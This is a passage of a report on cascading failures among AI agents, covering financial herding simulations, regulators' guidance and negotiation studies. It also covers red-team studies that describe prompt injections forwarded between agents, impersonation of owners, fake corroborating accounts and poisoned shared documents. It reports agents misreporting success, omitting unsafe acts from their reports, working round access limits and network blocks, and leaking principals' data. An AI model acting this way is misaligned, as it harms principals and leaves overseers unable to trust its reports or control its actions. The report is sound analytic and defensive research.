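In Kohli's simulation, spreading clients evenly across ten providers had no measurable effect on market-wide selling. The table shows how much several countermeasures changed the five-day fall when agents managed 5% of the market.

| Countermeasure | Change in the five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (± 5) |
| Much more personal advice | +6% (± 3) |
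| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (± 4) |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% (± 6) |
| A cap on agents' total trading on heavy days | −35% (± 4) |
| Different risk thresholds for different agents | −52% (± 6) |
| The last three combined | −63% (± 4) |

Adding providers did not help because an agent's views mostly concern which shares to own. An agent that prefers one share sells another to buy it, so the market as a whole hardly moves. But the risk checks require agents to cut their holdings across all shares, and the same rise in volatility triggers the checks on the same day. If the thresholds vary, some agents sell earlier and others later or not at all.

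The combination reduced the fall by 59–70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried, at no measurable cost to clients. Adding noise cost clients up to 2.3% a year because agents kept trading on the noise.

Diversity among providers did help against another kind of failure. Kohli gave agents a false, pessimistic view of the market for five days. When this affected only the largest provider, which had about 80% of clients, prices fell by 1.05%. When it affected only one of ten equal providers, prices fell by 0.19%. But when the false view reached every provider, as a false news story might, prices fell by about 1.2% regardless of how many providers there were.

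This resolves an apparent conflict with *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which recommends different models or strict limits on agents' total trading. The main risk it describes is an attacker using one prompt injection or false data feed to make all the agents on one model sell together. Adding more agents on the same model only increases what such an attacker can gain. Using different models can limit an attack that works on one model, but it can't prevent selling triggered by risk rules that the agents share.

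Kohli's figures are best used to compare countermeasures and are a poor forecast of the next crash. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The simulation's other investors never buy shares that have become cheap, which would soften a fall, or sell ahead of the agents, which would deepen it. The finding that shared opinions play a small role depends on agents disagreeing mainly about which shares to own. If real agents all concluded from the same news that clients should leave the market, provider diversity could matter more, or their shared views could make it useless.

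### Warnings from financial authorities

Financial authorities have raised similar concerns, mostly as warnings rather than measurements. Ross and colleagues warn that firms with similar models may come to behave more alike, citing a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. OSFI, Canada's banking supervisor, reports in an undated workshop summary that participants worried that models trained on similar data make correlated failures more likely.

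In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft guidance titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It lists 12 voluntary practices, one of which covers concentration among outside suppliers. According to The Asian Banker, the FSB warned in the draft that reliance on a few providers and on shared models and data could make institutions' behaviour more correlated and worsen herding in a downturn.

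The final version followed in October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now calls for closer human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear rules on when an agent must ask for approval. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", saying that agents do not reason like people. In the final text, it warns that agents may act outside their intended limits and disrupt connected systems, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

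Requiring a person to approve each sale would slow the kind of selling that Kohli describes, but it would not necessarily make the sales less synchronised. If agents send thousands of clients the same request to sell on the same frightening day, the clients may all approve it.

Synchronised trading by such agents is mostly a future danger for now. Financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, but the FSB's draft describes banks as more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions. Kohli cites a survey of 938 US investors in which 22% used AI tools to help with portfolio decisions, which is different from letting an agent trade.

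### Do different users make agents behave differently?

Two agents built on the same model can have different instructions, tools, memories and users. A cautious retiree's agent and a day trader's agent may behave very differently. Counting the agents that share a model could therefore overstate the risk of simultaneous failure.

Some evidence supports this. In the formula for agents' views, raising the personal part from 40% to 80% increases the number of effectively independent investors from about two to six. In Kohli's simulation, this reduced crowding into the same individual shares by 10–15%. Ross and colleagues found that much of the similarity in their simulated market arose because all the agents began with the same cash and shares and hit their limits at about the same time. Real clients start with different holdings, so their agents should be less alike than that experiment suggests.

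However, changing a model's instructions may not change its habits much. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work which found that computer code written by one model varied less than the code it had learned from, and that changing the prompt or the setting that controls randomness did not solve the problem. Six independent investors are also very few for a service with millions of clients.

Kim et al. and Ross et al. gave every model the same questions or scenarios, so they could not measure how much each user's own files and history would make two agents behave differently. The evidence so far therefore does not settle whether agents in everyday use would fail at the same time.

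How many agents fail at the same time also depends on the cause of the failure. Personal instructions can change an agent's judgement about whether to sell a share, but they can't keep it running when the provider's servers are down. A faulty update may be an intermediate case. If it makes agents swap day and month, travellers with different instructions will get wrong bookings on the same morning, but a booking for 25 June may still be correct because 25 can't be a month.

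## Experiments with networks of agents

Experimenters can estimate *p*, the chance in the spread formula that an agent acts on a message and passes it on, by connecting real agents, sending one a harmful message or planting a mistake, and counting how many others it reaches. They know where the failure began, which investigators of a real outage often have to work out. But they also choose the agents, the connections and the attack, so how well their results apply to ordinary use depends on how closely those choices match it.

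### Microsoft's test on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a human principal. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so it could act without waiting for a request. Agents posted on a forum, sent private messages, scheduled meetings, paid one another and traded goods. By the time of the attacks, they had weeks of conversation history and reputations based on other agents' votes.

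The platform had some basic protections. Agents with low scores lost access to certain tools, every agent had to wait 30 minutes between posts, and each could use its tools only a limited number of times.

In one test, the researchers sent one agent a message, presented as a game, in which they asked for private data from its principal's wallet and told the agent to pass the request on to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group shared the data and passed the request on. The message then came back to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their limits on actions. By then the agents had made more than 100 model calls, which their principals paid for.

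In this group, the formula's *p* was 1, but six successes are a small sample. If only 60% of agents would comply, six in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. Microsoft Research does not state how many times it ran the test, so the published run may also have been one of the more successful ones.

Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so *k* was 1 and the number of affected agents could not multiply. The message kept circulating because agents that had already obeyed it did so again. If it had asked each agent to forward it to two others, *R* would have been 1.2 even with *p* at 0.6, enough for an outbreak to grow.

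*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a later Microsoft post, states that such messages passed through more than 100 agents. The original report puts the number at six. The later figure is probably a mistake, because the original report uses "more than 100" for the number of agents on the whole platform and for the number of model calls. The post also cites the test as evidence that even GPT-5 struggled, but the original report does not break down its results by model, and the older models may have been easier to fool.

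### False accusations and false witnesses

The researchers also tried to turn the agents against one agent. They manipulated an agent with a good reputation into posting a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then prompted a few others to upvote and comment on the post. It drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents made up supporting details, for example that the accused agent had been testing what it could access. One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes.

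The agent that posted the claim wrote 108 of the 299 comments, and the other 41 agents wrote fewer than five each on average. Microsoft Research gives no figure for an ordinary post, so it is hard to tell how unusual that total was. The invented evidence is more worrying than the number of comments, because each false detail gave the next agent another apparent reason to believe the accusation. The welfare offices in the theory of feedback loops similarly treated each other's decisions as fresh evidence.

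The researchers exploited agents' habit of checking a claim with others before acting on it, which should make them harder to fool. They registered three accounts with official-sounding names, which required only the normal sign-up. Each account contacted the target agents about the same fictitious audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One named five of its real contacts and summarised its private conversations with each of them. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions, so the attack could continue to affect it after the conversation ended.

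Some agents refused because they did not accept agreement as proof, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential." Three witnesses are better evidence than one only if they are independent, and an agent that sees only account names has little way to check whether they are.

### Sources that nobody could trace

In the last attack, the researchers tried to get personal information from an agent without contacting it. They asked an intermediary agent to befriend the target and report back. The intermediary wrote its own request, which was friendlier and more detailed than theirs, and over five messages the target disclosed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. The intermediary relayed all of it to the researchers.

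The target never saw the attacker's name or wording, so a filter searching for the original text would have found nothing. Microsoft Research notes that only someone who could follow messages across the whole network would have seen the pattern. Microsoft could do this because it owned the platform, but in a network that spans several companies, each may hold only its own part of the record.

Some agents also forwarded fabricated security alerts to their own principals. An attacker could reach people this way without ever writing to them.

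### A defence that nobody designed

A small number of agents began to resist the attacks, although nobody had told them to watch for attackers. One started posting regular warnings about suspicious content, though its instructions contained only a general line about protecting its principal's private data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the most popular posts on the forum. Other agents later used the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and new agents picked up the same habits before they had encountered an attack.

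This lowers *p* in the formula. Microsoft Research does not measure by how much, and its account does not establish whether the manifesto or some other change at the time caused the later refusals. The defence spread through the same forum and votes as the false accusation, so popular posts can evidently make agents more careful or more credulous, depending on who writes them.

### Agents of Chaos

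In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested fewer agents but gave them much more freedom. They used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging accounts, memory files and a computer's command line. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account and a separate virtual machine, and could rewrite its own instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The paper reports eleven case studies, including one from after the two-week period.

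The agents were less independent than this suggests. People started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The agents rarely organised longer projects on their own, even when their owners told them to.

Several attacks worked because an agent obeyed the wrong person. One agent, Ash, gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, but forwarded the whole email with the number in it. A researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed this in the channel where they had already been talking, because the account's ID had not changed. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave the researcher administrative access.

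### Reports of success that were false

In some cases, an agent reported success when it had failed. A researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for this. After more pressure from the researcher, and after checking twice that the researcher really wanted this, Ash reset its entire local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner had to reinstall the software, and found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

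In another conversation, Ash told a researcher that it had removed her name from its records. It had removed the name from its memory files, but the name remained in the text of the current session. Ash also said more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but kept responding.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a false report becomes a record that people and other software may rely on. In the travel example, the first agent might notice the wrong date and report that it has corrected the booking when it has not. The principal would then have no reason to recheck the booking, and the hotel's agent would have no reason to ask about it.

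### What passed between the agents

Ash also agreed to help a researcher write rules for the chat server, and stored a link to the document in its memory. The researcher later added harmful rules to the document, and Ash followed them. It removed people from the server, sent emails without permission and tried to persuade another agent to shut down. It also shared the link with a different agent without being asked. Shapira and colleagues describe no harmful act by the agent that received the link, so the case demonstrates only one step of spread.

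A researcher posing as the owner later told Ash that a named person was planning violence, and asked it to warn everyone. Ash emailed the false accusation to its whole contact list and to others outside it. Within minutes, several people wrote to ask about it. A single affected agent with a long contact list can therefore do a lot of damage before any other agent is involved.

The researchers also told two agents to keep replying to each other. The exchange lasted at least nine days, and neither agent stopped on its own. It used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, which is roughly the length of a short novel, so the cost was small. The idea came from a false alarm. An owner had seen two agents replying to each other, apparently without end, and shut one down in a panic, but a person had been prompting them every few messages.

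### The attacks that failed

Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases in which the agents did better than the researchers expected. In the one most relevant to cascades, a researcher tried to make an agent publish a fake system notice with hidden instructions for any agent that read it. He encoded the text, put similar instructions into an image, and imitated configuration commands and administrator tags. The agent refused every version. Agents also refused to forge the sender of an email and to alter stored emails without going through the mail program.

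A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Mira complied and Doug refused. When the agents later exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like an attempt to map their systems, and Mira agreed to refuse them in future.

The two agents' agreement was less useful on another occasion. They received an email claiming that someone had stolen their owner's accounts, and both correctly rejected the claim. But they confirmed their answer by asking the account that the thief supposedly controlled, and each then treated the other's agreement as further support. Agents in Microsoft's test made the same mistake when they accepted three linked accounts as independent witnesses.

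A self-spreading message succeeded in Microsoft's test, but the ones tried here failed. The successful message resembled a game and the failed ones looked like attacks, but the models also differed. Neither team varied only the wording or only the model, so it's unclear from these experiments which mattered more.

### Why these tests give no failure rate

Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that certain weaknesses exist, and say they did not try to estimate failure rates. They did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one found a method that worked.

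Even a rare weakness matters in a deliberate attack because the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The risk of accidents depends instead on how often agents go wrong in everyday use. Researchers invited to break a system can't measure that rate, however many failures they find, and neither can Microsoft's test.

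### Vaccinating agents

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, did measure rates, but in a simulation where seven agents ran a chemistry laboratory, with roles such as manager, literature reviewer and robot operator. After work began, the researchers sent one agent a malicious instruction meant to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. They never sent it directly to the robot operator, which would probably have obeyed without passing it on.

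The researchers compared two kinds of defence. One was an instruction to beware of suspicious messages. The other was a "vaccine", a false first entry in the agent's memory that showed it refusing a different malicious request. Each defence had a passive version, which only encouraged refusal, and an active version, which also encouraged the agent to act against the attack, for example by warning others.

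The researchers ran 36 simulations for every combination of defence and model. In a separate experiment, they measured cooperation by giving agents harmless but unusual requests and counting how many the agents carried out. The table gives averages across five OpenAI models.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
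| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine cut explosions by more than half, from 23.3% of simulations to 10%. The written instructions were almost as effective, and the difference of about two percentage points is within the margin of error. The active vaccine's clear advantage over the instructions is that the agents remained useful, since the vaccines left cooperation almost unchanged. Peigné and colleagues write in their summary that the defences tend to reduce cooperation, but their figures show this only for the instructions.

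The averages hide large differences between models. With the active instruction, one version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion but carried out only 17% of the harmless requests. The same instruction raised GPT-3.5's explosion rate from 14% to 33% of simulations. The active vaccine helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the passive one did not help it at all. A defence that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again on the next. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

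The attacks were simple and used only 12 malicious instructions. Willingness to carry out odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, because a good assistant might reasonably question some of them. The test also did not measure whether the group finished its real work.

The agents seldom copied the malicious instruction word for word. They mostly passed on new versions of it, as the intermediary did in Microsoft's test.

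An operator who runs the whole laboratory can easily give every agent a vaccine. In an agent network, each principal or provider would have to add it separately, and an attacker could look for agents without it. The privacy manifesto on Microsoft's platform may have acted like a voluntary vaccine, because many agents read its argument for refusal.

### Failures without an attacker

Someone deliberately caused every failure described so far, but failures can also begin with an ordinary mistake, like the wrong date in the travel example. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) examined how agents respond to errors when nobody is attacking them. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or fetching data from a web page, and arranged for the file to be missing, the page to be unavailable or the system to refuse permission. They call it an accidental meltdown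 when an agent reacts to such an error with unsafe or harmful behaviour.

Researchers ran 2,000 tasks with simulated errors, mainly on four agent programs with eight models. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20, and a small trial used Claude Opus 4.8. In 1,297 runs, or 65%, the agent showed unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. Some of this was plans or attempts that came to nothing. The same procedure flagged only one such behaviour in 406 successful runs without an error.

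A language model did most of the classification. Human experts agreed with its labels for 96.5% of a sample of 260 behaviours. A second model checked 150 of the runs with meltdowns and agreed that a meltdown had occurred in 82% of them. The 65% figure is therefore approximate, but the contrast with error-free runs is far too large for grading errors to explain.

Most meltdowns happened because agents kept going after something went wrong. One agent tried to download a dataset from a site that was limiting its requests. It searched the site's directories, went through an outside service and found the owner's CV. It then sent the owner an unsolicited email asking for the data. In another run, an agent received a web page instead of the dataset, analysed the page's code as if it were data, and reported meaningless findings as a success.

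Agents left about half of the unsafe behaviours out of their final reports, including 41% of those they had successfully carried out. A principal who reads only the report would miss them. This is consistent with the false reports in *Agents of Chaos*, and the researchers here had not pressured the agent to hide anything.

Newer models were not safer in every respect. Among the OpenAI models, five of the 13 types of unsafe behaviour became more common as capability increased, including searching beyond the task and working round access limits. Making a model reason for longer did not reduce meltdowns. Jha and colleagues caution that they had too few runs on other companies' models to know whether the pattern is general.

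The 65% figure applies only to tasks in which an error occurred. If one task in 50 had such an error, the same rate would mean meltdowns in about 1.3% of all tasks. The real share could be higher or lower, because the study did not measure how often its seven kinds of error occur in practice. Several of the agents also had full access to files and the command line, so more restricted agents would have fewer ways to do harm.

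### From one agent's mistake to the next

Jha and colleagues tested agents on their own tasks, not in a network with other principals, but some of the failures could have had effects beyond those tasks. In roughly 900 runs with GPT-5 and a simulated error, they counted 192 cases in which an agent planned, attempted or made unauthorised contact with a third party. The email tool was simulated, so no third party received a message. In the trial of Claude Opus 4.8, an agent found a way round a network block and saved the method in its memory, where later sessions could use it.

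One failure that affected real people occurred while the researchers were preparing the study. An agent could not find a file on a colleague's website, so it searched the colleague's public code repositories and read every text file in them. One file contained a well-known AI safety test with questions about biological weapons. OpenAI blocked the account the agent was using, and the university administration and campus security eventually became involved.

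Whether a mistake spreads among agents depends on how the recipients handle it. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that run on the same model are less able to correct each other, because they tend to miss the same errors.

*From Spark to Fire* tested how agents react to errors passed on by other agents. It planted a false fact, standing in for an accidental error, in the first agent's instructions in each of six multi-agent systems. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the false fact, even in some systems where one agent was assigned to review the work. An agent may give its own instructions more weight than a casual remark from another agent, so the experiment probably overstates how easily an ordinary slip would spread. The agents in each system also worked together on one task, whereas agents with different principals may have more reason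 to question what they receive.

These experiments cover separate parts of how an accident becomes a cascade. Jha and colleagues observed failures that began without an attacker, and *From Spark to Fire* followed a planted error through a team. None of them followed an unprovoked mistake from one principal's agent to another's. Researchers with a platform like Microsoft's could test this by putting a wrong date in one agent's calendar and counting how many other agents act on it before one checks it.

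## Experiments with agents that negotiate and buy

An agent's mistaken purchase can be harder to correct than a wrong date in a calendar, because the seller may refuse a refund. When agents act for both the buyer and the seller, they can exchange a dozen offers and agree on a price before either principal checks on them. The principals may then owe money or goods on terms that no person has read.

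One side may also have a much better model than the other, as one side in a lawsuit may have a much better lawyer. An agent's instructions often include what its principal most wants to hide, such as the highest price they would pay, and the other side's agent can keep probing for it.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent could search the listings, question businesses, receive offers and pay.

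The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = *V* × *F* − *P*

Here *V* is the value to the customer of getting everything they asked for, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price paid. If the items cost $20 on average, a correct order at that price scores $20, and the same order at a restaurant without the live music the customer asked for scores −$20.

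When the agents received the three best-matching businesses at the start, several models came close to the highest possible total score. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. As the number of results rose from 3 to 100, the score fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many were listed, and a longer list gave them more chances to pick unsuitable ones.

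Every model that bought reliably strongly preferred the first offer it received. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* blog post reports that GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, chose the first offer 80% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 87%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 93% and GPT-4o 100%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so businesses would gain more from replying faster than from improving their food or lowering their prices.

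The size of that advantage is uncertain. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each may come from as few as 15 purchases. In a related test of search order, the businesses were identical. If the competing offers were equally good here too, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. But an agent that takes the first offer gets a worse deal when a better one arrives second, and it can't find out whether one will unless it waits.

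The researchers also let some businesses use dishonest descriptions, which claimed fake awards, invented thousands of happy customers, warned of food poisoning at competitors, or included prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted everything except the most aggressive injection. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B (from the Chinese company Alibaba), injections often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, which are small models, also paid more to businesses that merely claimed awards or popularity. The paper describes GPT-4.1 as resistant, but a caption in the blog post describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini.

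All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The market was also static, so agents could not learn from a bad meal and businesses had no reputation to lose. Real customers might avoid a restaurant that had cheated them, which would make lying less profitable than it was in the simulation.

### Strong and weak bargainers

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents bargain over a price. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller for 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and only the buyer's agent knew the budget, which ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

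The researchers measured the effect of unequal models by comparing 39 negotiations in which every pairing reached a deal. They used DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the strong agent.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from retail price | Payment compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
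| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

A weak agent cost sellers much more than it cost buyers. Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' loss as lost profit, but their percentages compare payments, so the percentage loss of profit was probably larger. A seller who paid $80 for a product and sells it for $86 instead of $100 receives 14% less money but makes 70% less profit. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so property dominates these figures, and they may not hold for cheaper products such as headphones.

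Some agents also broke their principals' limits. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 1.7% and 0.5%. Better bargainers did not always stay within budget more often. OpenAI's o3, the best bargainer overall, went over budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the much weaker GPT-4o mini.

Agents would probably overspend less often than this in ordinary shopping. The researchers set some budgets below the seller's cost to see whether agents would walk away, and no model overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price. But this also means the overspending fell on the buyers with the least money.

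Some agents for buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, often after the seller's agent asked for the budget and then raised its price to match. The researchers had told buyers' agents not to reveal the budget unless necessary. Agents with larger budgets also won smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Part of this gap results from the test's design, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only complete a deal at a discount.

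Newer work suggests that differences between models persist. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested weaker and stronger models in bargaining between supply-chain firms. The stronger models realised more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left their own side worse off. Agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and realised 95% of the possible gains. But they took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational bargainers, and only 66% of the gains remained after the researchers applied a penalty for delay. That penalty may be too harsh for agents that can finish a round in seconds.

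### What a seller can learn from the conversation

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a test of agents' loyalty, includes an agent offering a used Honda for $15,000. Its instructions set a minimum of $12,000 and forbid it to reveal that minimum. The buyer starts by asking for the lowest price the seller would take, and an agent that gives it could cost its principal $3,000.

Explicitly telling an agent to keep information secret reduces leaks but does not prevent them. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a set of negotiations among several agents, GPT-5 leaked 35% of its private information when the need for privacy was only implied and 25% when its instructions stated that need. These figures include hints as well as full disclosures.

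An agent can also reveal a customer's budget without being told what it is. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had agents shop for headphones in 720 simulated conversations. Half the agents had a secret budget between $50 and $500. The others had only a description of the customer, such as a graduate student who watches every dollar or an audiophile who cares little about price. A separate agent then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

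The estimate rose by $1.00 for every $1.00 increase in the budget assigned to the customer when the agent had only a description, and by 21 cents when it had a secret number. Removing every clue to the customer's identity from the conversations lowered the $1.00 increase only to 93 cents. The student's agent, unlike the audiophile's, still asked whether an extra $40 was worth it. Alavi and Nozari conclude that no privacy instruction can prevent this leak, because the agent reveals the budget by representing its customer well.

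The researchers used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for every role, which may have made the conversations easier to interpret. They also invented the customers, so the estimates match their idea of what a student or an audiophile would pay. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) adds that an agent's response times and the size of its concessions can reveal how close it is to its limit.

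Leaking what a buyer values doesn't always cost the buyer money. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side valued. The agents understood it but did not reliably get better deals, and the final terms mostly followed the opening offers. A seller could still feed the leaked information into ordinary pricing software, which sets a price without bargaining.

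### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting the volunteers. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

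Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel, and people exchanged goods based on the results of only one run. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These are large differences in a market where the average price was about $20 and half of the items sold for $12 or less. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

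The people with Haiku did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because with so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. An average near 4 can also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. And since the run that counted used only Opus, no participant lost money by having the weaker model, so they had much less reason to notice a difference than if they had.

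Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions. If this holds elsewhere, a person or organisation with a weaker model can't easily make up for it by telling the agent to bargain harder.

Some agents also made commitments that their principals might have stopped. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another made up a recent house move while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog.

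The volunteers worked for the company that made the agents and were trading with colleagues, so strangers with more at stake might bargain less kindly and complain more.

### A small loss on many deals

Suppose ten million households each let an agent make 200 purchases a year, at an average price of $20. If weaker bargaining makes them pay 2% more, as in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, each purchase costs an extra 40 cents, which adds up to $80 a year per household and $800 million for all of them. With the gap of $2.45 per purchase from Project Deal, the extra cost is $490 a year per household and $4.9 billion in total.

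Few people would investigate a difference of 40 cents, so the loss could continue for years. However, both estimates compare a weak agent with a strong one. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, even GPT-3.5 got 3% off the retail price, so a household that used to pay full price would still save money.

The household losses that Zhu and colleagues describe as "systemic financial risks" are ordinary consumer harm, even at $4.9 billion. Sellers receive what the households lose, one household's loss doesn't cause another's, and shops and banks keep working. The harm is serious, particularly if poorer people have weaker agents, but regulators already have ways to deal with unfair prices. It would become systemic only if agents' purchases disrupted businesses on which other people depend.

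### How purchases could disrupt other businesses

A bias that many agents share can create systemic risk. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a mock shop with eight products and randomly varied the products' positions, prices and ratings. All three main models favoured the top row. The study's estimates imply that moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen over a product that didn't move by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference.

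*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that agents' biases are easier to exploit than human shoppers' biases because they are uniform and consistent. Allouah and colleagues found that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted sales substantially between products and reversed the model's preference from the bottom row to the top. A manufacturer could therefore lose customers overnight without changing its product or price.

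How much this matters depends on what share of purchases agents make. In the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. Suppose a model update lowers the rate at which agents choose the watch from 45% to about 25%, while human shoppers still choose it 45% of the time. If agents make 10% of all purchases, the manufacturer's sales fall by about 4%. If they make 80%, sales fall by about 36%, enough to threaten the company and its suppliers.

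Using several providers would soften such a shock but would not help with the preference for first offers, which Bansal and colleagues found in models from several companies.

That preference could also lead many agents to the same supplier, since the fastest seller would win most orders. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compared simulated markets with earlier experiments on people and found that agents traded more often than people but concentrated their trade much more. If the favoured supplier fails, all its customers' agents may turn to the next one at once and overwhelm it. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), existing protocols let agents reach a seller, pay and check identities, but none yet has a rule for who gets a product when many agents want it.

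Automatic re-ordering could spread the disruption further. Suppose customers buy 100 crates of beer a week from a retailer. The retailer orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a factory. Each firm's agent keeps enough stock for two weeks at the latest rate of demand.

One week, customers buy 105 crates. The retailer's agent orders 115, which is 105 to replace them and 10 to raise its stock. The wholesaler's agent sees demand rise by 15, so it orders 115 plus 30, or 145. The distributor's agent orders 145 plus 90, or 235. A rise of 5 crates in shop sales has raised orders to the factory by 135. If customers buy 105 again the next week, the retailer's agent orders only 105 and the wholesaler's 85. The distributor now has more stock than it needs, so its agent orders nothing.

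This is the bullwhip effect, which researchers have long studied with a simulation called the Beer Game. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that when agents play, their orders can differ from one run to the next even when demand and stock are the same, which is a further source of instability. No agent in the beer example makes a mistake or overspends, so a check on each purchase might find nothing wrong. The synchronised selling in financial markets also came from rules that looked sensible for each client.

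People who play the Beer Game also produce the bullwhip effect, so requiring a manager to approve each order would help only if the manager could see that customers in the shop were buying just five more crates.

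## Experiments on human-like behaviour and trust

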